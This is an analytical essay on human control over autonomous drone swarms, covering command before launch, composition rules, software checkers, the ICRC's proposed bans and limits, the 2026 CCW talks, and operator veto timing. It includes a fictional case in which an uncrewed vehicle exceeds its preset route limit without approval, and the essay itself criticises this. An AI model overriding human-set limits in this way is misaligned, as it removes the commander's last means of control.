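Hepworth and colleagues want to replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They take control to mean that a person watches the machine and can intervene, which slows the machine down and gives the enemy a radio link to attack. Under command, the human still decides the purpose and limits and remains responsible, while the machine works out how to do the job.

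Hepworth and colleagues assess which principles of mission command fit machines. They rule out mutual trust because a machine cannot trust its commander. In 2020, Robert Bunker had answered "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four answers to "yes", with some qualifications, citing recent progress in AI and a fictional story they wrote for the purpose.

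The story is about an ambulance rather than a weapon. A soldier is badly wounded and aircraft cannot get through, so the commander sends the casualty to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The commander picks one of three routes the vehicle offers and orders it to report, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message fails and it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

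Hepworth and colleagues consider this a success for mission command, and for an ambulance it probably is. But the vehicle went past its limit when the commander could not object, and its software based that decision on the purpose of the mission. If an armed vehicle had crossed the edge of a strike area in the same way, it would have overridden the only human control left. Anyone who relies on limits set before launch therefore needs software that treats them as absolute, which means giving up some of the initiative that makes mission command attractive.

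### How to draw up an advance control directive

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, used the same phrase earlier for a stricter scheme. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, borrows from medicine the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. An advance control directive would do something similar for a machine during a set period when nobody can intervene. The preparation would go roughly like this:

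1. Staff collect what they know about their own forces, the enemy, the terrain and the likely weather, and engineers build a simulated copy of the battlefield and the machines.
2. A team made up of the commander, legal advisers, and experts in simulation, decision-making, technology and operations runs scenarios in it. They slow down fast actions and speed up slow ones so that people can follow each choice. For a swarm, they run many fast simulations and study how much the results vary.
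3. The team decides what the machines may do in each situation, which conditions trigger which action, and in what sequence.
4. They send the orders to the simulated machines, check that the machines interpret them properly, and adjust the settings.
5. The commander signs the directive.
6. During the mission, the software compares sensor data with the scenarios in the directive and carries out the actions authorised for them. It keeps a record and hands it over when contact resumes, and the team uses this to improve the next directive.

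The document would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the conditions it is fit for, and the types of mission the commander authorises. It would set out the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and which functions the manufacturer is responsible for and which the commander is. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and record-keeping.

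Devitt argues that any autonomous weapon somebody considers justified should have a directive, but does not argue for using such weapons. The scheme is demanding, but it has the great merit of making people think slowly while they still have time. Devitt acknowledges a lot of evidence that care directives, the medical precedent, fail to change the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and nobody can discuss every possibility beforehand. Battles are hardly more predictable, and a directive might not fully explain emergent behaviour.

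Devitt also compares a commander's approval to a patient's consent. A patient who agrees to treatment on misleading information has not really consented, and a commander who signs off with only partial information is not truly responsible for what follows. The commander's responsibility therefore depends heavily on the quality of the tests and simulations. If people exercise control before launch, cutting testing weakens that control. Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon in June to ask how it would limit the risks if its revision of Directive 3000.09 compressed testing.

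### Decisions the engineers have already made

Some of the choices come before the commander's order. In his Lieber Institute essay on swarms in Ukraine, Burak Oktenli argues that the composition rule largely determines where a human can make a decision, and that engineers and commanders set this rule long before the swarm flies. He describes three such rules.

Under one rule, the group attacks only when every drone's own targeting threshold is met. Small Ukrainian teams worked in roughly this way early in the war, but people confirmed the targets and each confirmation was recorded, so investigators could easily tell who decided. If the drones lose contact with their operators and software confirms the targets instead, people decide only what the threshold is.

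Another rule treats an operation as a success if enough drones reach their targets, even though many will not. People decide how many is enough, but no single drone's conduct shows whether the operation as a whole respected the law. When the other drones follow a lead drone, an enemy who deceives the leader also deceives the followers. The decision in this case belongs to whoever set the leader's parameters, and Oktenli asks whether that person understood what the followers would do.

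A made-up case shows how much the rule can matter. Five drones observe a vehicle. Each drone's image classifier has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a tractor for a rocket launcher and a 90 per cent chance of recognising a real launcher. Suppose their errors are independent, and the idea of "enough members" applies to identifying the target, so that the swarm treats the vehicle as a launcher if any three of the five drones classify it as one.

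| Rule | Chance of attacking a tractor | Chance of attacking a real launcher |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 59% |
| Any three must agree | 0.9% | 99% |
| The leader decides | 10% | 90% |

The rule that is safest for the farmer lets about four launchers in ten escape, so a commander under pressure has a reason to want a looser one. It is also generous to assume that the drones err independently, because five drones that run the same software and look at the same tractor through the same dust will tend to make the same mistake. If they always erred together, the tractor's chance of being attacked would be one in ten under every rule.

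Oktenli wants lawyers to examine the composition rule in the review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. Before the swarm flies, reviewers should be able to say at what point a human makes a judgment in each mode of operation. This seems right, because a commander who does not know the rule cannot fully understand what the order authorises, and the examination would cost little compared with building the swarm.

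### Golden Horde's playbook

The US Air Force tried something close to this kind of control in Golden Horde, a project that tested bombs able to share data and coordinate after release. Its research laboratory, AFRL (2021), gave the bombs a list of "plays", which are predefined group behaviours that the bombs can switch on or off when certain conditions hold. A mission planner also loaded rules of engagement in advance.

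In the first test, in December 2020, an F-16 released two bombs, which communicated with each other and detected a GPS jammer. The jammer was not the top priority under the preloaded rules, so the software picked two other targets. But the bombs carried an improper software load, and the new target locations never reached their navigation systems. Both bombs hit a failsafe location instead. In the final test, in May 2021, six bombs selected a play from their onboard playbook, accepted a target update in flight and struck their targets, according to Eglin Air Force Base's *Golden Horde completes final test flight*.

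The failed test is fairly good evidence that humans exercise control before launch. People had decided where the bombs should go if something went wrong, and the bombs went there. But the fault also came from the preparation, and a mistake in the rules or the target list might have caused harm.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) called the bombs semi-autonomous because they followed preset rules and approved plays. Under Directive 3000.09, the test is whether an operator selected the targets. AFRL addressed that test more directly by saying that people had also preset the targets and that no machine learning selected or changed them, as Project Ploughshares' *Autonomous collaborative weapons* reports. Ploughshares, a Canadian peace group, wondered whether later systems would adapt their plays in ways operators had not anticipated.

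Designers have a reason to let swarms use learned tactics. *Trust in Sparse Supervisory Control* (Lange, Verbancsics and colleagues, 2013) compared scripted and learned tactics for seven simulated vehicles guarding a square area. The two did equally well when threats could come from any side. When threats came from only two sides, the learned tactics did significantly better, and with eleven vehicles they missed no threats, while the script gained almost nothing from the extra vehicles. But the researchers, who worked mainly for the US Navy, had trouble interpreting the learned tactics. Scripted tactics are easier to approve before launch, but they are also easier to beat for an enemy who changes tactics.

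### Software that checks every action

Engineers can also separate the program that plans from a checker that enforces the limits. The planner may be a neural network that nobody can fully explain. The checker sits between the planner and the weapon, runs fixed tests on each proposed action, and blocks any action that fails. The checker can be simple enough for reviewers to read every line of its code.

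*Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026), by the British arms company BAE Systems, describes a "governance" layer of this kind. BAE says the layer checks every action against rules of engagement, human authorisation, safety policies and geofences (boundaries drawn on a map) before the machine carries it out. The company compares this to a human drone operator, who also works within delegated authority and refers some decisions to superiors. BAE gives no test results. In its example, the drones find a target, plan the strike and then stop because a human must make the next decision, so they would presumably keep waiting if the link were down.

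A checker works best for limits that engineers can write as numbers. It can compare a position with a boundary, or a clock with a deadline, and block every action that breaks the limit. To check the type of target, it has to rely on the image classifier, so a rule that requires 95 per cent confidence does not stop a mistake the classifier makes with 97 per cent confidence.

### A sample order

Suppose a commander sends out ten drones, each with one warhead, with instructions to search a square 4 kilometres on each side for 40 minutes, attack only one model of rocket launcher, and stop if they lose the link to the operator or their position fix.

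| What the order settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Drones attack only inside 16 square kilometres | Where in the square, and what stands next to the target |
| No attack begins after 40 minutes | When in the 40 minutes, and which launcher comes first |
| Only one model of launcher is a target | How confident the classifier must be, and what to do about decoys or abandoned launchers |
| The swarm can make at most ten attacks | How many drones hit the same launcher |
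| A drone stops if it loses its link or position fix | How long a gap counts as a loss, and where the drone goes next |

This is a much better order than "destroy the enemy's rockets". The last line would prevent the double strike in the earlier example, provided drone A noticed in time that its radio had failed. It would not protect against a false satellite signal, because a drone that receives one still has a position fix, even though the fix is wrong.

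The most serious gap in the order concerns civilians, because a launcher parked beside a bus queue is still a valid target. The commander may have checked that the area was clear, but a bus at 40 kilometres an hour can cross the whole square in six minutes, so that check is out of date for most of the mission. The commander could forbid attacks when a camera detects a person within 100 metres. But launchers have crews, so the rule would protect nearly every launcher in use, and it would still miss people indoors. To fix the rule, someone would have to program the software to tell crews from bystanders and decide how many bystanders are too many, which commanders are legally supposed to judge case by case.

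The rule about the link causes a different problem, because it lets the drones attack only when the operator can reach them, so the commander is still relying partly on supervision. A commander who wants the swarm to keep fighting through jamming has to delete that rule, and control then depends entirely on the other rules.

### Subordinates who can ask and refuse

The same order would work differently if it were given to a lieutenant with a platoon. The lieutenant can ask beforehand about the village in the corner of the square. If the lieutenant finds a launcher next to a bus queue, he or she can wait ten minutes for the bus to leave, even though the order didn't cover that situation. And if the order turns out to be a very bad one, the lieutenant can refuse to carry it out.

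Paratroopers who took Scharre's guidance literally would have shot French villagers, who, like the enemy, were not dressed as paratroopers. A commander can give soldiers such loose guidance because they already know whom they must not shoot, but for a drone, someone has to write that exception down.

Lange and colleagues argue that commanders can recognise what a ship's crew is doing, and judge whether it fits the mission, partly because they share a language and an education with the crew. They share neither with a machine, so they would have to build up trust in it by training with it repeatedly.

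Supporters of command before launch can answer some of this. The vehicle in Hepworth and colleagues' story repeats its mission, route and main constraints to the commander before it leaves, as a soldier would. This would catch many misunderstandings, but not a situation that nobody had foreseen. Engineers can also build in refusals, such as never firing outside the square, but only for cases they anticipated. Human subordinates have failings too. Soldiers panic, get tired and may chase a fleeing crew over the boundary to avenge a friend, which a drone will not do.

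Their main reply is that tighter limits make up for the missing judgment. Devitt says that designers can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for, and that the machine will not alter those restrictions itself. The commander could shrink the sample order to a square 500 metres across, around a known launch site with no houses or roads, and allow five minutes. This would cut the area to 1/64 of the original and the time to one eighth. The commander would then know roughly what an artillery officer knows before firing a shell, which nobody expects to exercise judgment.

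The reply succeeds for that order, but a commander who already knows where the launchers are has much less need of a swarm. A swarm is most useful for finding launchers that move and hide across a wide area, and a square 500 metres across would rarely contain one. As the commander widens the square to find more launchers, it includes more roads, farms and villages, and so more of the situations in which a lieutenant would have stopped to ask.

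## The view that weapons whose conduct cannot be foreseen should be prohibited

If a swarm is safe to send only into an area so small that it has little to do there, some people conclude that nobody should send it. They object to a weapon that has a lieutenant's freedom without a lieutenant's judgment. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To use force lawfully and morally, a person must understand what a weapon is likely to do and be able to limit its effects.
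2. Some swarms behave in ways that no commander or operator can understand or limit well enough.
3. So nobody should use those swarms.

Few people dispute the starting point of this view, which is that the laws of war already forbid weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Morally, it is also wrong to fire through a closed door without knowing who is inside, even if the room turns out to contain only enemy soldiers.

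The main dispute is over which swarms count as unforeseeable. An operator may be able to foresee a swarm's effects without being able to foresee its plan. If an operator picks three trucks in an empty field, the drones may divide them up unexpectedly, but they will destroy at most those three trucks. In the earlier case of the truck beside the apartment block, how the drones divide the targets does matter. The argument therefore applies only to swarms whose unforeseen choices could change who or what gets hurt.

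A ban on all autonomous weapons would go much further than a ban on unpredictable ones. It would cover the Phalanx gun, which chooses its own targets, even though its crew knows fairly well what it will fire at. Many campaigners also want to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and unpredictability is only one of their reasons. They would ban even a completely predictable sentry gun, such as one that shot everyone who crossed a line.

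### How much a person has to understand

Richard Moyes's test, under which people must know how a system reached its decision, is demanding. A commander could release a swarm over an empty firing range, know the worst it could do, and still fail the test if nobody knew how the drones chose their targets. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, used a looser phrase in a statement to the UN talks in March, calling users' "functional understanding" of a system a key component of meaningful human control. On a natural reading, a commander would need to know when an image classifier tends to fail, but not what happens inside it. That standard seems more workable, and officers already apply something like it to radar.

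Verbruggen's 2019 survey, published in the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament series, is probably the best support for the claim that people cannot understand some swarms. Its findings about testing and operators' mistakes show that swarms are hard to control, but not that every swarm is impossible to control. Better tests or displays might make some swarms easier to control.

PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, draws attention to mobility and complexity. Unlike a ship's gun, a drone that travels far may meet surroundings that nobody anticipated at launch. Complexity grows quickly with the number of drones. Ten drones form 45 pairs that might exchange bids or lose contact, and a hundred form 4,950. Militaries have managed each difficulty separately, but a large attack swarm has both at once. A cruise missile travels far but heads for a fixed target, and the Aegis ship-defence system is very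 complex but stays with its crew.

### What the Red Cross would ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has called for a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2021. It gives its legal reasoning in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The ICRC wants to ban two kinds of autonomous weapons and restrict all others.

One proposed ban would cover unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose design or use prevents the user from understanding, predicting and explaining how they work and what effects they have. The user needs only "a reasonable degree of certainty" about the effects, which includes knowing how the weapon's sensors work, what it treats as a target, and how it might malfunction. The ICRC expects weapons with machine learning and "certain swarm technologies" to be among those that fall under the ban.

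The ICRC argues briefly that complex swarms may show emergent behaviour, so people can predict their performance only as a set of probabilities that depend on what the drones encounter. The ICRC finds it hard to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such a weapon.

This step needs more support than the ICRC gives it. Artillery officers also work with probabilities, because shells scatter around the point they aim at, but they can measure that scatter on a range and expect much the same in battle. The better objection to swarms is that the odds measured in testing may not hold in war, because they depend on jamming, decoys and losses, all of which the enemy is trying to change. The ICRC also begins its paragraph with swarms but concludes that "machine learning-based" weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature. It is therefore unclear how the ICRC would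 judge a swarm that runs a simple auction without machine learning, where anyone who knows the bids and the rule can work out the result.

The ICRC's case against weapons that keep learning is stronger. A drone whose software changes during an attack may use force in circumstances its user never foresaw. The ICRC also says that states must repeat their legal review when learning alters how a weapon selects or engages targets. States could not conduct this review during a mission, so in practice the rule would exclude swarms that keep learning how to choose targets after launch.

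The other ban would cover autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. A soldier who was a lawful target a minute ago may now be wounded or trying to surrender, and a civilian is a lawful target only while taking part in the fighting. The ICRC doubts that a pre-programmed profile can capture such changes. The ban depends on what triggers the strike, so a drone could still destroy a rocket launcher and kill its crew, provided the drone was reacting to the launcher.

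### What the Red Cross would restrict

All other autonomous weapons would face limits on their targets, time, area, number of attacks and surroundings. The earlier sample order, which sends ten drones to hunt for rocket launchers, is a useful test.

| Limit the ICRC wants | How the sample order does |
|---|---|
| Attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars | Meets it, because launchers qualify |
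| Limit the duration and area | Sets both, at 40 minutes and 16 square kilometres |
| Limit the scale, including the number of attacks | Allows ten at most |
| Use the weapon only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | Fails if the square contains a road or a farm |
| Let a person supervise, intervene and switch the weapon off, as far as feasible | Meets it if orders arrive in time, because drones that lose the link stop |

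The ICRC proposes no figures for time, area or number of attacks, so a government could let a swarm operate for 12 hours and still say it had set a limit. Treaties can be more exact. The ICRC points out that the Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons that contain "fewer than ten explosive submunitions", each of which must find and attack a single object. If negotiators applied the same limit to swarms, the ten drones in the sample order would exceed it by one.

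The rule about civilians would change the most. It would keep swarms out of places where civilians are present, so nobody would have to program a drone to weigh bystanders against a target, as with the launcher beside the bus queue. Autonomous swarms could then operate at sea, in deserts and in areas whose inhabitants had left, but in little of the farmland where launchers are hidden.

The rule about targets would also burden armies. The ICRC contrasts a tank, which is military by nature, with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is carrying ordinary passengers again by the time the weapon strikes. A supply truck raises the same problem. Drones in Ukraine attack infantry and supply vehicles every day, and under these rules a person would have to select each of those targets.

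The ICRC treats every strike by an autonomous weapon as part of an attack that began when a person activated the weapon. On this view, the user must make sure at activation that every possible strike would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time until the weapon stops. An officer couldn't check every way a swarm might divide up its targets, but could ask whether the worst of them would be lawful. If ten drones attack five launchers in an empty desert, the worst result may be ten warheads on one launcher, which is wasteful but legal. If one launcher stands near houses, ten warheads there could be a crime. This reading of the ICRC's position is helpful because it lets a commander approve a swarm without knowing its plan, provided the limits set on it make even its worst plan acceptable.

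The ICRC proposes a softer rule for supervision. It wants people to be able to supervise and stop the weapon "to the maximum extent feasible", and where this is not feasible, it wants the weapon to destroy or disable itself. A commander who expects heavy jamming could therefore say in advance that supervision is not feasible and rely on a self-destruct timer. The 1907 Hague Convention on sea mines was stricter. It required a drifting mine to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lost control of it, and a swarm built to that rule could not keep fighting for hours under jamming.

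A swarm that divides up three targets picked by its operator probably falls outside both the bans and the limits, because the ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous if it only navigates by itself or locks on to a target that a person has already chosen. Such a swarm could still send two warheads to the truck beside the apartment block.

### The expert group's text

Governments have been discussing rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that bans or restricts particular arms through separate protocols. The CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) records that the previous mandate asked a group of government experts to draw up elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted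 its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work.

The draft that went into the last session contained a provision very close to the argument for a ban. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains that paragraph 32 prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Paragraph 36 required human judgement and control and listed practical measures to achieve them. Other paragraphs called for tests in realistic and varied conditions, and for weapons that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

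The ICRC thought the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, though it left out two of the ICRC's main demands. The draft did not ban weapons that target people, and it dropped an earlier rule limiting attacks to objects that are military by nature. Human Rights Watch also welcomed the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations and its emphasis on the human role in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

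The wording on control kept changing. The December 2025 version of the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2026) referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". During the talks, a revision reversed the order to "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece's delegate preferred the original but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. The order matters because "control" without "human" in front of it could include control by software.

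On the last day the chair also explained which weapons the text covers, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Coverage depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. If attack planners choose a particular formation, it is a "specific group of targets", which the text treats differently from a class of objects from which the weapon itself chooses. A swarm told to find any tank of a certain model is therefore covered. This explanation is clearer than Directive 3000.09, but it does not settle how the text applies if a chosen formation scatters before the swarm arrives.

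Turkey's delegate then said for the record that the text created no new legal obligations and did not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also read the paragraph on human control as permitting autonomous functions within limits that a person authorised earlier. This is very close to the view that people exercise control before launch. States could agree on the text partly because it allows such different readings. A commander who loses contact with a swarm would get different advice depending on whose reading applied.

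### What the November conference decided

The convention's members held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules, and according to Jurist, a legal news site, they wanted a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters midway through the conference. Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding agreement or being open to negotiating one, so not all of them were firmly committed.

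The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. Turkey had said in September that the expert group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

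The talks ended on Saturday with a compromise. Delegates agreed that the expert group would "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, but not that it would "negotiate" one. Once the group has a draft, it will recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

The new mandate goes further than the old one because the group must now produce an instrument, not just elements for one. But states have not agreed to a treaty by 2028. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a binding text at the end of the two years as easily as it could in November. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and spoke of a glass "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had hoped for a binding deal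 in 2026.

### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of the ICRC's proposed treaty can cite the ICRC's own view that a weapon nobody can control is already illegal. If so, a new treaty seems to add nothing, and it might even suggest that such weapons had been legal until then. They can add that existing law requires many states to review new weapons before using them, so a swarm whose conduct cannot be foreseen should never reach a battlefield.

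The ICRC replies that governments disagree about what the existing rules require of autonomous weapons, and that general rules do not give engineers or commanders enough detail. It cites landmines, which the general ban on indiscriminate weapons already covered. States still adopted special restrictions on them in 1980 and tightened these in 1996, and in 1997 most states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. The number of people harmed by mines then fell steeply.

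This is a good answer for the ICRC's own limits. A rule against using autonomous weapons near civilians would settle a question that existing law leaves to a commander's judgment. The answer works less well for paragraph 32 of the expert group's draft, which forbids weapons whose effects people cannot limit "as required by" existing law. Two governments that disagree about that law today could both accept the paragraph and still disagree. The opponents would be largely right about a treaty made up mostly of such provisions.

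### Old defensive weapons

A definition broad enough to cover swarms also covers weapons that have caused far less concern. The ICRC's definition, for example, includes guns such as Phalanx and the systems that protect tanks from incoming missiles. The expert group considered proposals to define the weapons by their purpose or primary function but did not adopt them, so calling a gun defensive does not exempt it.

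Although Phalanx is covered, it would not necessarily be banned. It attacks missiles, which are military by nature, and navies already use it within most of the ICRC's other limits.

The objection has more force on land. An automatic gun that protects a city from attack drones operates among civilians, so it would break the rule that autonomous weapons may be used only where there are no civilians. Taken literally, the rule would require a person to approve each shot in the places where a quick defence saves the most lives. Negotiators would need an exception for weapons that fire only at incoming missiles and drones, and they would have to write it narrowly, because an attack swarm's escorts also shoot down drones. Anti-vehicle mines would also have trouble meeting the limits, because they can lie unattended for months and may not distinguish a tank from a tractor. Many supporters of a treaty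 would welcome that, unlike the armies that rely on such mines.

### Checking what the software does

Inspectors can count missiles, but they may be unable to tell by looking whether a drone needs human approval for each attack. A software update could also add or remove that requirement overnight. Predictability is even harder to verify, because inspectors would need the test results and probably the code. Turkey has said that the expert group's text must not require states to share source code or training data.

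The ICRC's paper does not propose a way to verify compliance. Supporters can point out that other weapons treaties also work without intrusive inspections. The 1995 protocol against blinding lasers has no inspectors, and the mine ban relies mainly on governments' own reports. Investigators can also check some of the limits from outside, such as whether a drone hit a tank or a bus and whether the place was inhabited. They could sometimes establish how long an attack lasted and how far it spread.

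A crater can show where a weapon struck but not whether a person chose the target, and one bad strike does not prove that the weapon was unpredictable. Limits on targets and places are therefore much easier to enforce than a ban on weapons whose users cannot explain them. A treaty could require states to keep test reports and mission data for investigators, but a government that had broken the rules would have a strong incentive to withhold them.

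### Rivals that stay outside

The most difficult objection to a ban concerns countries that refuse to join. The ICRC concedes that military powers have been reluctant to give up anti-personnel mines before their potential enemies do, and it sees the same reluctance behind the lack of nuclear disarmament. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, decided to leave the treaty that bans those mines.

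One answer is that a careful army would lose less from a ban on unpredictable weapons than it seems, because a swarm that surprises its own commander may attack friendly troops or waste all its warheads on one target. But self-interest may not stop an army from accepting a swarm that wins nine battles and destroys a village in the tenth, particularly if the village belongs to the enemy. An army would also lose more from the ICRC's restrictions than from its ban on unpredictable weapons, because the restrictions also rule out many swarms that work as intended.

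The ICRC's other answer is that states should act early. States banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them on a battlefield, so no army had to give up a weapon it depended on. Large swarms that find their own targets while out of contact with their operators are still only predicted, which suggests states have some time left to act. But several governments expect swarms to decide a war, which none expected of blinding lasers, and small groups of drones in Ukraine already pass targets to one another.

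States that want binding rules could also negotiate a treaty among themselves. Governments made the mine ban and the cluster munitions treaty outside the convention after talks inside it had stalled or produced too little, and some observers and former military officials now suggest doing the same for autonomous weapons. Such a treaty would govern which weapons its members buy and how they use them, though it would not bind Russia or the United States. Arms companies that wanted to sell to dozens of governments would have a commercial reason to build swarms that meet the limits. Countries that expect to face Russian drones would probably be the hardest to persuade to sign.

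## Can an operator notice a fault and stop the swarm in time?

With or without a treaty, many armed swarms will fly with an operator who is supposed to stop them if something goes wrong. Even the ICRC's proposed rules rely on that operator wherever supervision is feasible. The protection this operator provides depends partly on whether there is enough time to intervene, and partly on whether people watching fast machines notice when one makes a mistake.

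### The time a veto takes

An operator can stop an attack only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to transmit < time from commitment to impact

A drone commits to a target when it turns onto its final run. The operator may have seen that target on a list beforehand, but if the drones keep rebidding for targets, the list can change until the drone commits.

Suppose a drone commits to its attack 300 metres from the target and flies at 25 metres a second, so it hits 12 seconds later. Suppose also that the operator needs 4 seconds to notice that something looks wrong, 8 to understand what the drone is attacking, 3 to decide, and 1 to send the order. These figures are invented, but they are not harsh on the operator. The steps take 16 seconds in total, so the order arrives 4 seconds after the explosion. Even if an alarm cut the noticing time to 1 second, the order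 would still arrive 1 second too late.

If the drone commits at 1,000 metres, the operator has 40 seconds. That is plenty for one drone but not enough for ten that commit together, if the operator has to judge them one at a time.

| Distance at commitment | Time available | One drone | Ten drones judged in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 12 s | Order arrives 4 s late | Every order arrives late |
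| 1,000 m | 40 s | 24 s to spare | Orders reach two drones in time |
| 4,000 m | 160 s | 144 s to spare | Tenth order arrives at the moment of impact |

A button that stops the whole swarm avoids the queue, since it takes 16 seconds however many drones there are. This is a good argument for the view that the ability to step in is enough. But the button cancels nine valid attacks along with the faulty one, and an operator who believes that the other nine targets are about to fire rockets will hesitate to press it. Designers could instead make the drones commit 16 seconds apart, so that the operator could judge each one. The tenth drone would then begin its run 144 seconds after the first, and by then the first explosion would have warned people at the other targets to move.

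A veto can also fail after it arrives. In the three-drone example, suppose the operator sees that target 1 is a school bus and calls off drone A. If the software only marks A as unavailable, it puts target 1 up for bidding again, and B, which had the next lowest bid, turns towards the bus. To stop the attack, the veto has to reach every drone and remove the target from each one's list.

### How many vehicles one person can manage

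Fan-out is an estimate of how many vehicles one operator can manage. A common formula is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator spends on it at each visit. If these are 120 and 15 seconds, the operator can visit eight other vehicles while the first works alone, so the fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can handle, is nine. If waiting, for instance for a vehicle to answer, adds 10 seconds to each visit, fan-out falls to 120 / 25 + 1 = 5.8, or five whole vehicles.

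Such a figure does not establish a safe limit for armed drones. The operator who manages nine vehicles looks at each one for 15 seconds in every 135. If one of them began a 12-second attack at a random moment and no alarm sounded, the operator would have only a one in five chance of looking at it at any point during the attack.

The formula suits vehicles that work independently, such as drones that each photograph their own stretch of pipeline. For a swarm, its result can be too low, because an operator can task a whole group with one order. The result can also be far too high, because the formula works only if vehicles need help at different times. Drones that share an image classifier tend to make the same mistake together, and if ten of them need attention at once, the last waits 135 seconds. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*,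 consider it impractical to name one swarm size that a person can manage, since the limit varies with the task, the interface and the swarm's behavior.

### Letting a swarm settle

The formula also treats neglect as harmful, though a swarm may do better if its operator leaves it alone for a while. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues call this "neglect benevolence" in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012). They asked 21 people to steer 40 simulated ground robots around a square 100 metres on each side and find 40 coloured targets. A target counted only when at least six robots detected it at once, so operators had reason to keep the robots together.

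The operator could order the swarm to take a heading, but each robot read the order with a random error. The robots then averaged their headings with their neighbours' until they were moving the same way. Each new order introduced new errors, so the robots had to start averaging again.

Everyone did the task once with no delay, once with a 10-second delay in each direction, and once with the same delay plus a display that predicted where each robot would be.

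| Average per person | No delay | Delay | Delay and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders sent | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity (higher means a more cohesive swarm) | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

People who had to wait for results sent fewer orders, and their swarms held together better, which is decent evidence that a swarm benefits from time to settle. But they still lost about three targets to the delay, so letting the swarm settle did not make up for late information. The predictive display recovered most of the loss, and the remaining difference was small enough to be chance in a group of 21.

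An operator who needs to stop an attack can rarely wait like this. If the picture is 10 seconds old and an order takes 10 seconds to arrive, the 16 seconds in the earlier example become 35. A drone that commits at 1,000 metres leaves the operator 40 seconds. The predictive display would also be less useful for a swarm that bids for targets. It extended each robot's current path in a straight line, so it could not have shown that drone B was about to turn. Walker and colleagues measured how well people steer a swarm, and nobody in the study had to judge whether a target was the right one.

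Intervening can also do harm. In *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017) argue that an operator with too much influence becomes a single point of failure, because one person's mistake then reaches every robot. But their simulations also show why somebody should be able to overrule a swarm. They had 100 robots choose a site without an operator, in roughly the way honeybees choose a nest, in ten environments. In eight of these, more robots settled on the best site than on any other. In the other two, about 70 per cent settled on a worse site closer to their base, and fewer than 10 per cent chose the best one. An operator therefore should not assume that a swarm is right because most of it agrees. How much influence the operator should have is still unclear, since Crandall and colleagues only sketched how control might trade off against robustness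 and did not measure it.

### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The best evidence that one person can run a large swarm comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme that tested small drones and ground robots in mock towns on US Army training grounds. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report on the programme's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and answer their title's question "Yes!" They belonged to one of the two teams that built OFFSET's swarms.

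The commander wore a virtual reality headset and saw a model of the town with an icon for each vehicle. After starting a prepared mission plan, the commander sent groups on set tasks, such as surveying a building, and usually let the software pick the vehicles. Adams compared this to a quarterback picking a play and adjusting it slightly, according to Oregon State University.

*Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces* (Williamson, Taranta and colleagues, 2023) describes another OFFSET interface, in which the operator assigned tasks by drawing symbols on a map. A server broke each task into simple commands, and the robots bid to carry them out. Each symbol was blue while its task was in progress, then turned green if the task succeeded or red if it failed. Green meant only that the robots had carried out the order, so the symbol would have turned green even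 if the order was a mistake.

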